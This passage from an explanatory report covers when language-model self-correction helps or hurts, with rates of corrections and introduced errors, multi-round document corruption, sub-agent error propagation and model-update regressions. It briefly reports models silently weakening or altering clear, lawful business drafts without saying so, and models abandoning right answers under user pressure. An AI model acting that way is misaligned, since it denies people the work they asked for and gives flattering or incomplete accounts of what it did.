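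Zhang also used earlier results to select one of the three policies for each of the 82 combinations, and in 10 of them the selected policy was less accurate than keeping the first answers. The gates may perform somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because Zhang could not rule out that test cases were used to set up some of them. The study also left out the leading commercial models. It is good evidence that no single policy suits every model and task, but the shop can't look up its own best policy in Zhang's tables.

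### Choosing after seeing both answers

A gate that compares the first answer with the revision has more information, but it has to recognise the better answer, which models often can't do. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems. At least one of the eight was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model selected a right one on only 41.9%. Its selections achieved 36% of the improvement that a perfect selector could have made.

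The order of the answers also matters. Reitich gave a model four candidate answers to each of 200 arithmetic problems and asked it to select one. When the original answer was listed first, the model kept it 79% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the candidates, the model chose whichever came first 67.5% of the time and kept the original answer only 28% of the time. The estimated correction rate rose from about 26% to 35%, but the introduction rate also rose, from about 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77%, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance.

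Some of the original set-up's apparent caution was therefore a preference for whichever verdict was listed first. If the shop asks a model to choose between two verdicts, it should present them in both orders. Accepting a revision only when the model picks it both times would probably block some introduced errors, but also some corrections.

A gate can also accept part of a revision. Suppose the shop takes claims by phone and a language model tidies the transcripts. In a 100-word message, the speech software gets 95 words right. If the model corrects two of the five wrong words but changes three of the right ones, the transcript gets worse, and one of those three might be the order number. The shop could let the model change only the words that the speech software had marked as uncertain. This would protect most of the right words, but it would also keep any wrong word that the software hadn't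 marked.

### How low the introduction rate has to be

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost a net eight correct answers out of 200 when it reconsidered them without outside help, which suggested that this kind of revision was a poor default. Newer models have given mixed results. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change for o4-mini. The other four models lost accuracy, including GPT-5, which is newer than o3-mini and o4-mini.

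Liu and Meng found that models with an introduction rate below about 0.5% kept or improved their accuracy, while those above it lost some. The shop shouldn't adopt 0.5% as a general limit, though, because the break-even point depends on baseline accuracy and the correction rate. At a correction rate of 10%, the break-even introduction rate is about 0.5% for a baseline of 95% but 3.3% for a baseline of 75%. Zhang's results include clear gains at much higher introduction rates. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on arithmetic while changing 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

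Liu and Meng also tried a "verify-first" instruction, which tells the model to check its answer before changing anything. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini's introduction rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision raised its accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. One round of revision at a 2% introduction rate can't lower accuracy by more than two points, so the original loss presumably built up over repeated rounds. The instruction made almost no difference to models that already introduced very few errors. Its main effect was to prevent the loss in accuracy, since GPT-4o-mini still hardly improved.

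In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B answered trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then had a chance to change it. It confirmed 95% of its right answers and rejected about half of its wrong ones. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only 27% of the time. Gemma 3 27B rejected 31% of its wrong answers, and when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about 34% of the time. For both models, the verdict largely determined whether the answer changed but had little effect on whether the change corrected the error. Overall accuracy rose by about four or five percentage points.

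The verification method also matters. *S²R* (2025) compared two methods on competition mathematics. When Llama-3.1-8B solved the problem again and compared the results, it accepted 87% of right answers and caught 67% of wrong ones. When it examined the existing answer without re-solving the problem, it caught 78% of wrong answers but accepted only 77% of right ones. When baseline accuracy is high, solving again would usually be the safer check because it rejects fewer right answers.

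A gate can also make results worse. One of Liu and Meng's methods used the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop revising. It prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models, again with no outside information. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. The others included two sets of reasoning questions and one of expert-level questions. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with c and e calculated from the published shares.

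| Task | Accuracy | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Reasoning, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On the logical formulas, Haiku could test each answer by substituting it back into the formula, so it had little reason to abandon a right one. None of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the formulas. On the expert questions, Haiku abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, probably because many had been guesses. Its accuracy still rose slightly because nearly nine in ten of its first answers were wrong, though a rise that small could be chance.

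Gemini 3 Pro gained less than most other models on the reasoning questions, partly because it started above 80%. On the open-answer questions, it also corrected a smaller share of its errors than Haiku did, which fits Li's finding that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to correct.

A very high revision rate can itself be a warning sign. In a word game that required one-word clues, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell. If the shop's re-reader rewrote nearly every letter, the shop would have reason to suspect the instructions even before labelling any letters.

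### Why CorrectBench looks more favourable

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared many correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench and concluded that they can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The table shows how much the effect depends on the test and the method. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In Reflexion, it writes a reflection on its earlier attempt and tries again, with or without outside tools. The last column gives the average across all the correction methods that Tie and colleagues applied to each test.

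| Test | First answers | Self-Refine | Reflexion, no tools | Reflexion, with tools | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 18.6% | +22.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 | +11.0 |
| Algebra word problems | 61.2% | +8.2 | −12.9 | +7.0 | +4.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 75.1% | +6.7 | −10.1 | +6.2 | +2.9 |
| Common sense | 80.0% | +1.1 | −16.1 | +2.3 | −1.8 |
| Questions needing several facts | 80.8% | +4.7 | −11.2 | +7.2 | +0.8 |
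| School arithmetic | 86.5% | +5.3 | −18.8 | +3.4 | −1.1 |

Baseline accuracy explains much of the pattern. On the science questions, a method raises accuracy if its correction rate is more than about a quarter of its introduction rate, but on school arithmetic the correction rate has to be more than six times the introduction rate. The science baseline is suspiciously low for four-option questions, on which random guessing would score 25%, so some of the gain may come from the models answering properly on the second attempt.

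The choice of method also matters. Reflexion lowered accuracy on five of the six tests when it ran without tools, but raised it on all six when it had them. For most tests, the averages Tie and colleagues published match the individual results only if Reflexion without tools is left out, so correction looks better in those averages than it does here.

Some of the gain may have little to do with correcting a previous answer. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on school arithmetic by 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine did. This wasn't true on every test, but before paying for a re-reader, the shop could test whether the first program does as well when asked to reason step by step.

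CorrectBench used about 100 questions per test, so differences of a few points are uncertain. The table also gives only net changes, so it can't show which methods would need a gate.

### Outside checks and training

Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models correct themselves well when they have reliable outside feedback. Recent experiments show how this feedback affects the rates of corrections and new errors. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks a solution into separate claims. A model checks the claims in order, running Python code for any calculations. It stops at the first claim that fails, diagnoses the problem and reworks the solution from that point, for up to three rounds.

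Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, each attempted 170 competition problems with their reasoning modes switched off. All the methods below revised the same 680 first answers, of which 42.2% were right.

| Method | Basis for revising | c | e | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflection | the model's own reflection | 10.2% | 4.2% | 46.3% |
| Self-Refine | the model's own feedback | 17.3% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
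| ProgCo-Py | a program that tests the final answer | 13.2% | 1.0% | 49.4% |
| Zou and colleagues' method | claim-by-claim checks with code | 38.7% | 1.7% | 63.8% |

Both methods that ran code changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than the two that relied on the model's own judgment. Claim-by-claim checking also corrected far more wrong answers. Zou and colleagues' counts imply that their checks flagged 78% of the wrong first answers and 7% of the right ones. The revision then corrected about half of the flagged wrong answers and made five of the 20 flagged right answers wrong.

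A shop could also use the checks to decide which cases to pass to staff. In 88 of the 680 cases, the solution failed its last check and the procedure returned the latest version anyway. Only 18 of those answers were right. If staff handled those 88 cases, 70% of the remaining answers would be right, up from 64%.

Running a check in code doesn't help if the check is badly chosen. In one problem, the task was to find every possible remainder of a certain formula. The model tested whole numbers up to 50, found nothing missing and accepted its answer, but the number 51 gives a remainder that wasn't on the list. The method also used about 89,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem with one of the models, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. When Zou and colleagues limited both methods to 40,000, Self-Refine was more accurate.

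*BiVerify* (2026), which checks mathematical solutions both forwards and backwards, made 261 corrections and introduced 22 errors in 1,190 cases. Checking only forwards introduced the same number of errors but made 51 fewer corrections. A better check can therefore increase corrections without introducing more errors.

Training can also help, but not reliably. Kamoi and colleagues found that large-scale training can teach models to correct themselves, and Tsui's example of training on corrected mistakes, described earlier, suggests the same. On CorrectBench, however, the specially trained models generally did worse than the other methods, which Tie and colleagues attribute to small models and narrow training. A shop that buys a model "trained for self-correction" would still have to measure both rates on its own claims.

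### Instructions and added material

Rewording an instruction is easy, and it can change both how often a model corrects errors and how often it introduces them. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same answers to the reading questions. One was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more strongly an instruction urged switching, the further introduced errors exceeded corrections. Telling a model to "find the mistake" may therefore lead it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

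Giving a model extra material can make its revisions worse, even when the task and instructions stay the same. In an experiment on short Python programs, Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it read only the task and the program, and 100 when it also read material that another model, Mistral, had written about the task. Eighty-three programs failed only with the extra material and 11 failed only without it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

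The experiment couldn't measure corrections because every program worked at the start. The full set had another 603 programs that failed their tests, and Mistral's material would have had to produce at least 72 more corrections among them to make up for the 72 additional broken programs. Perhaps it would have, but the shop could avoid the question by supplying such material only after a test has failed. It could apply the same rule to notes from another system, showing them to the re-reader only for claims that an independent check has flagged.

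### When a user objects

A customer who writes "that's wrong, check again" also prompts a revision. The message may contain new evidence or only apply pressure. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested how three models, including GPT-4o, responded to objections on mathematics and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of all cases, to a right answer in 43.5% and to a wrong one in 14.7%.

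That is about three helpful changes for each harmful one. But both figures are shares of all cases, so they aren't c and e, and their ratio depends on how often the first answer was wrong and the objection right. The shop would see a different mix, because customers object to refusals and hardly ever to payments. If 80 of every 100 disputed refusals were correct, the model would have to accept justified objections at a rate at least four times as high as unjustified ones to correct as many decisions as it made wrong.

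Simple objections produced the most changes toward right answers, while objections that cited a source produced the most changes toward wrong ones. This is awkward for the shop, since a customer can easily invent a policy clause or a consumer law. Fanous and colleagues also report that once a model had given way, it usually continued to do so, with a persistence rate of 78.5%.

Those models are now old, but in the search-agent experiment described earlier, the newer gpt-oss also dropped right answers when a user insisted on different ones. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests models against expressions of doubt, appeals to authority and explicit wrong suggestions. It also tests whether a model accepts right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Both abilities are necessary, because a model that never changed its answers would resist every wrong suggestion but correct none of its errors.

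When a customer complains about a refund decision, the shop can have the claim reviewed again with any new photo or receipt but without the customer's demand for a particular verdict. The software would then accept a change only if something in the file supported it. Customers with genuine claims but no documents would lose out under this rule, so the shop would need to send those claims to staff.

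## What happens over many rounds of revision

In the earlier example, the re-reader raised the number of right verdicts from 1,800 to 1,826 out of 2,000. The shop could keep running it on its own output. Agents do something similar when they edit the same customer record week after week. If c and e stay constant, a short calculation gives the level where accuracy will end up. In practice the rates often change, and long chains of edits can do much more damage than you would expect from a single round.

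### If both rates stay constant

The simplest model puts every verdict in one of two states, right or wrong. Let pₜ be the accuracy after t rounds. The accounting formula then gives the accuracy after the next round:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − e) + (1 − pₜ)c

Accuracy stops moving when a round makes as many corrections as new errors. This happens at the break-even baseline from earlier, here called L:

L = c / (c + e)

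Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives:

pₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − c − e)(pₜ − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance to L by 1 − c − e. With c = 0.40 and e = 0.03, L is 93.0% and the multiplier is 0.57, so each round removes 43% of the remaining distance.

| | Less accurate first program | More accurate first program |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 90% | 95% |
| After one round | 91.3% | 94.15% |
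| After two rounds | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| In the long run | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The starting accuracy makes no difference in the long run. If a shop paid to improve its first program from 90% to 95% accuracy, running this re-reader enough times would bring accuracy back down to 93%.

Individual verdicts also keep changing after accuracy has settled. At 93.0%, each further round would correct about 56 of the 2,000 verdicts and make about 56 others wrong, so whether a customer gets a refund could depend on how many rounds the software runs. Of the 1,800 verdicts that were right at the start, 54 would be wrong after one round, 85 after two and about 126 in the long run.

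### Yang and colleagues' test of the model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, a paper for the EMNLP conference on language processing, derived this model in different notation:

accuracy after t rounds = U − αᵗ(U − initial accuracy)

Here U is the limit, and α is the share of right answers that the model keeps (1 − e) minus the share of wrong answers that it corrects (c). So α equals 1 − c − e, and U equals c/(c + e).

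The team measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Each round asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. The tests covered eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination. The predicted and actual curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the limit without passing it. For Llama3-8B, the team also checked that the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. When they artificially set its initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, accuracy always ended at the same level.

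The limit can be lower than the starting point. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic fell each round towards its limit. If an answer key ends revision as soon as an answer is right, e is zero and accuracy approaches 100%. With c at 40%, the shop's accuracy would then rise from 90% to 94% after one round and 96.4% after two. Yang and colleagues conclude that outside checks are more promising than repeated self-review.

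Their models are now old, and they tested only revision without outside help. They also left for later work tasks with many reasoning steps, where constant rates seem least likely.

### Why the rates may change

The errors that survive a round are rarely a random selection. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 200 wrong verdicts come from slips, of which the re-reader corrects 80% in each round, and the other 100 come from misleading files, of which it corrects none. In the first round it corrects 80 of the 200, so c is 40%. Leaving new errors aside, 20 slips and 100 errors from misleading files remain. The second round corrects 16 of these 120, so c drops to 13%. The constant-rate model would predict 48 corrections.

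The history of an answer can also matter. Yang and colleagues' models saw only the latest answer, but a chat model usually sees the whole exchange. Fanous and colleagues found that once such a model has given way, it may keep doing so. Losing the history can do harm too. In one condition of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on increasingly long tasks, the software pruned the agents' record, and the agents lost their own earlier reasoning. This is a different problem from failing to find a fact in a long document.

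One error may also cause others. If the re-reader enters the wrong delivery date, every later step that uses the date starts from a mistake. The coding agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment also built on earlier mistakes. When this happens, the introduction rate rises after the first error, so the two-state model predicts too few errors.

### Chaining two different steps

Many systems pass an output through several different revision steps instead of repeating one. If the first step has rates c₁ and e₁ and the second has c₂ and e₂, the combined rates should be:

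combined correction rate = c₁(1 − e₂) + (1 − c₁)c₂

combined introduction rate = e₁(1 − c₂) + (1 − e₁)e₂

A wrong output ends up right if the first step corrects it and the second leaves it alone, or if the first step fails to correct it and the second does. The calculation assumes that the second step treats all right outputs alike, whether they were right from the start or were corrected by the first step.

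Reitich tested this assumption on three sets of 600 problems, each made up of 500 arithmetic problems and 100 pairs of linear equations. Mistral first revised its answers with Llama 3.2's help, as in the earlier experiment. A third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked each answer and replaced the ones it judged wrong. Within each set, the combined rates were close on average to the rates measured from start to finish, but for one group of problems they differed by 13 percentage points.

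Predictions for new problems were less reliable. When Reitich used two sets to predict the third, the pooled rates overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on the linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to about two and six points. Combined rates can help the shop choose which chains to test, but it still has to compare the first verdicts with the final ones before relying on a chain.

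### Twenty edits to the same document

Unlike a one-word refund verdict, a document has many parts, and each edit can damage any of them. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when a model edits the same document 20 times. Microsoft Research released their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. It covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and Python code.

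Checking 20 edits would normally require a correct version of the document after each one. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. It then merges the files back into one ledger in date order, in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original, so any meaningful difference is an error. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

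For each field, a program written for that field scores how much of the original survives. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. The documents were real, ran from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the models didn't need. A model that ignored both instructions would return a perfect copy, so the team also checked that the models attempted the edits.

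The table gives average scores, out of 100, for seven of the 19 models.

| | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |

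By the end, the three strongest models had lost 25% on average, and all 19 models had lost 50% on average. The exception was Python, where 17 of the 19 models preserved the files without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Four GPT models repeated the test with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and scored six points lower on average than without them. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Using tools at least doubled the text the models had to read, and they still wrote out many files directly instead of editing them with code. The tasks also required understanding the text, so a short program could rarely do the whole job.

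About 80% of the total loss came from rare, severe failures. Laban and colleagues call these critical failures and define them as round trips that lower the score by at least ten points. GPT 5.4 had one in the first round trip in 14% of its runs, and by the end 55% of its runs had had at least one. The average therefore describes few individual documents well, since nearly half the runs had no critical failure, while in others a single round trip could lower the score by 30 points or more. Stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer interactions, but they weren't better at avoiding small errors.

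Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting material, while the strongest did most of theirs by introducing errors into material they kept. Someone skimming the document is less likely to notice these errors than a deletion.

### Why a short test did not predict a long one

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, but Kimi was ahead by 16 points after 20. A single round trip gives a rare failure only one chance to occur and covers only one of the five to ten editing tasks that come with each document, so it may reveal little about the edits on which two models differ.

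Extrapolating from the first round trip doesn't work either. If every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first, GPT 5 would have ended at about 41 and Kimi at about 39. GPT 5 ended only seven points higher than that, and Kimi 25 points higher. The first-round average is a poor predictor probably because some documents and edits are much riskier than others.

Longer documents and unneeded files also did more harm as the number of interactions grew. Each additional 1,000 tokens in a document lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. Removing the unneeded files raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 after 20. A company that tested only a single edit might conclude that such files were harmless.

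Four of the models continued to 100 interactions. Their losses slowed but didn't stop, and GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7. The two-state model suggests why there might be no comfortable level at which the damage ends. Each session sees only the current version, so if an earlier one has deleted a ledger entry, a later one usually can't restore it. The correction rate for such losses is close to zero, and so is the limit c/(c + e), however small e may be. (The match is loose, since the benchmark measures similarity and doesn't simply label documents right or wrong.)

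### The limits of DELEGATE-52 and results on newer models

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) clarifies that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, not a measure of a model's overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction. The researchers describe their tool set-up as simplified and say that production systems can limit the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of such systems.

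The models have also improved. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, and the versions in the study are only 16 months apart. Current models would probably score higher still, but the evidence on newer systems comes from other tests, which don't repeat the 20-interaction design.

*WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents. Many still struggled with single edits, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to coordinate several edits in one document. In *DocOps* (2026), agents made local edits that looked reasonable but lost track of the document as a whole, leaving outdated or misplaced parts. Some edits also broke formulas, styles or tables. These findings suggest the problem remains, but they don't show how fast damage builds up in the latest models.

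Some of the newest models also change content on purpose. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the requested content without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. Each case involved a single draft, so the experiment can't show whether such changes build up over several rounds. But a second agent that receives only the draft can't tell that its terms differ from those the parties agreed on.

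### Errors that pass from one agent to another

In large tasks, an agent called the orchestrator often divides the work among sub-agents, which each do a part and report back. The orchestrator might catch a sub-agent's errors or pass them on. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested this with document collections that contained false material. The orchestrator had a sub-agent read the documents and then relied on its report. The paper tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a reference system built for research. The table gives the number of cases that ended in an error.

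| | Sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator | Weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Codex | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| Reference system | 11 of 540 | 553 of 900 |

Delegation alone did little harm, but a strong orchestrator often failed to catch a weaker sub-agent's errors, and the error rate rose as the sub-agent got weaker. In three other document collections, orchestrators made no errors in 59 attempts when they read the material themselves and 32 errors in 60 attempts when they delegated. This second comparison is less well controlled, because the orchestrator reading alone chose between two named options, while the sub-agent had to write a summary.

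Errors can also pass from a parent agent to its sub-agents. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), sub-agents inherited outdated notes from a parent, although they also had all the evidence needed for the task. More capable models relied less on the outdated notes, apparently because they compared them with current ones. When there were no current notes to compare, the outdated ones harmed even the strongest models. Extra reasoning didn't solve the problem, and the most reliable remedy was to select carefully what the parent passed on. In the shop, this would mean giving the re-reader the customer's file and a few verified facts, but not the first program's whole working record.

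### When to stop and where to insert checks

Before adding a round, the shop should estimate how much it will gain. At constant rates, the first three rounds on the 2,000 claims would add about 26, 15 and 8 right verdicts. If the first round lowers accuracy, later rounds at the same rates will lower it further, so the shop shouldn't revise the verdicts at all. Because the rates may change, the shop should save every round's output for its test sample and calculate c and e for each round. It should stop after the last round in which corrections clearly outnumber new errors.

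The best reason to stop revising the verdict on a live claim is that it has passed an outside check. Getting the same verdict twice in a row is weaker evidence, because a persistent error also repeats. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats self-correction like an engineer's feedback loop and uses stability to decide when to stop, but it also tracks how often answers oscillate. If a refund verdict goes from "pay" to "refuse" and back to "pay", the shop should send the claim to staff instead of running a fourth round. The shop also needs a fixed maximum number of rounds, in case a verdict neither passes the check nor settles.

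In a long chain of edits, the spacing of the checks matters more than the total number of rounds. With GPT 5.4's results, a check after the first round trip would find a critical failure in 14% of runs, and the shop could go back to the previous version. A single check after ten round trips would find at least one critical failure in 55% of runs, and staff would have to work out which edit caused it. If the shop can't check every edit, it should prioritize those that split, merge or classify a whole file, since Laban and colleagues found these harder for models than local changes. It should always check before the software makes a payment or sends a letter.

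The check has to suit the document. Counting the records would reveal a deleted refund but not an altered amount, so the software should also compare totals, order numbers and every field the edit should have left unchanged. General-purpose similarity measures, including a GPT 5.4 judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in Laban and colleagues' purpose-built scores. *DocOps* likewise found that an agent's general rereading of its own output fell well short of the precise checks the documents required.

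Every step should have access to the original file as well as the latest version, so that later steps have some chance of correcting earlier errors. A sub-agent's report should include the passages it relies on, and the orchestrator should read them itself when they could change the verdict.

To run its own round-trip test, the shop could also have the agent split a copy of last month's refund records by product, merge them back together and compare the result with the original. The test should use files as long as the real ones and run for at least as many edits as the agent will make between checks.

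## Checking a model update for cases it newly gets wrong

The shop will eventually replace the language model behind its refund verdicts, because a better version has come out or the vendor is withdrawing the old one. The replacement is a revision step, like the re-reading. But a re-reader handles one claim at a time and leaves the first verdict on file, while an update changes how all future claims are judged. After the switch, nobody sees what the old version would have decided, so the shop has to compare the two versions, preferably beforehand.

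### Negative flip rate and negative flip impact

Yan and colleagues count negative flips, the cases that only the old version gets right, as a share of all cases:

negative flip rate = negative flips / all cases

Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, added a measure of how many of the new model's mistakes the old one didn't make:

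negative flip impact = negative flips / the new model's errors

Suppose the shop tests both versions on 2,000 old claims. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3% of all claims go from right to wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,840 | 160 | 2,000 |

The negative flip rate is 60/2,000, or 3%. The introduction rate, e, is the same 60 claims divided by the 1,800 that were right before, or 3.3%. The negative flip impact is 60/160, so the shop would have avoided 37.5% of the new version's errors by not updating.

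The negative flip rate equals p × e, so it is close to e only when the old version was accurate. If the old version had been right on 40% of claims, a negative flip rate of 3% would mean an e of 7.5%. Papers also use the term inconsistently. Sheng and Lu use "negative flip rate" for e, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong.

Negative flip impact works poorly as the only limit for a release decision. If the new version had corrected all 200 old errors and still introduced 60, its accuracy would be 97%, but its negative flip impact would be 100%.

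Neither measure suits a text such as a refund letter, which is better or worse rather than right or wrong. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) score the old and new versions of each text, then report the share that got worse and the average drop in score. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old one.

### Measurements on language models

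Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, extended the measure to language tasks by replacing the model behind several text classifiers. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger model raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of all cases flipped from right to wrong (negative flips). Cai and colleagues then studied software that turns sentences into structured commands, as a voice assistant does, and found that up to three in ten of the new model's errors were negative flips.

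Those were small models that the researchers had trained themselves. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports the most careful measurement on commercial models. Xu and Wu put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

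| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Expert knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Expert knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

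Every row contains changes in both directions. Chance probably doesn't explain them, because the same procedure found almost no reliable changes when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels. But the shop will probably see fewer changes on routine claims, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The last column isn't quite a negative flip rate, because a question that went from 100% right to 75% right counts as worse even though the new model still usually answers it correctly.

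Some of the losses came from formatting. Sol's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under looser marking that ignored differences in format. If the shop found the same pattern, it might recover most of the lost verdicts by changing how its payment software reads them.

Updating the model that does the checking can also introduce errors. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, keeping the instructions fixed and comparing the grades with human ones. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced negative flips in 2.3% of cases, compared with 28.0% for moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The 28.0% must be a share of all cases, although Yu and colleagues describe both figures as shares of the older model's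 right grades. GPT-4o Mini was right at most 60.3% of the time, so losing 28% of its right grades could have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. Measured as e, the loss was nearly half of the right grades.

More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. When the models graded against a list of specific questions, the loss between the two GPT models shrank to 11.5%, but the loss between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash grew from 4.8% to 11.5%. If the shop uses a model to judge its letters, it should therefore remeasure the judging model's error rates after each update to that model.

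### Training a new model to keep the old one's right answers

The most direct remedy is to train the new model to agree with the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues call their version "focal distillation". The developer first runs the old model on every training example and records the score it gives to each possible label. Training then penalizes the new model for wrong labels, as usual, and adds a second penalty for scores that differ from the old model's. The second penalty is six times as heavy on examples that the old model got right. The other examples still need some of this penalty, since removing it from them left most of the negative flips in place.

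Developers can also combine models by training several copies from different random starting points and averaging their scores, which cancels out many of the copies' individual quirks. This helps less when the old and new models are different kinds of model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it cut negative flips by 56% on average when both versions used the same underlying model, but by only 21% when the new one was larger. Training for agreement cut them by 31% and 36% in the same two cases, respectively.

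Cai and colleagues combine the versions differently, by generating ten answers with the new model and keeping the one the old model rates most probable. This gave fewer negative flips than either of the other methods in their tests and slightly raised accuracy, but both models have to stay in service.

Interpolation avoids that cost by merging the two models into one. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start from the old model, train it further on the old and new data together, and then average the two sets of weights:

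merged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

A larger α preserves more of the old behaviour but eventually loses the gain in accuracy. The developer can adjust α after training, for example if users complain. The method depends on training the new model from the old one, because a mixture of two separately trained models can be much worse than either. The method also failed on one of the six updates tested, in which a news classifier gained a fourth topic.

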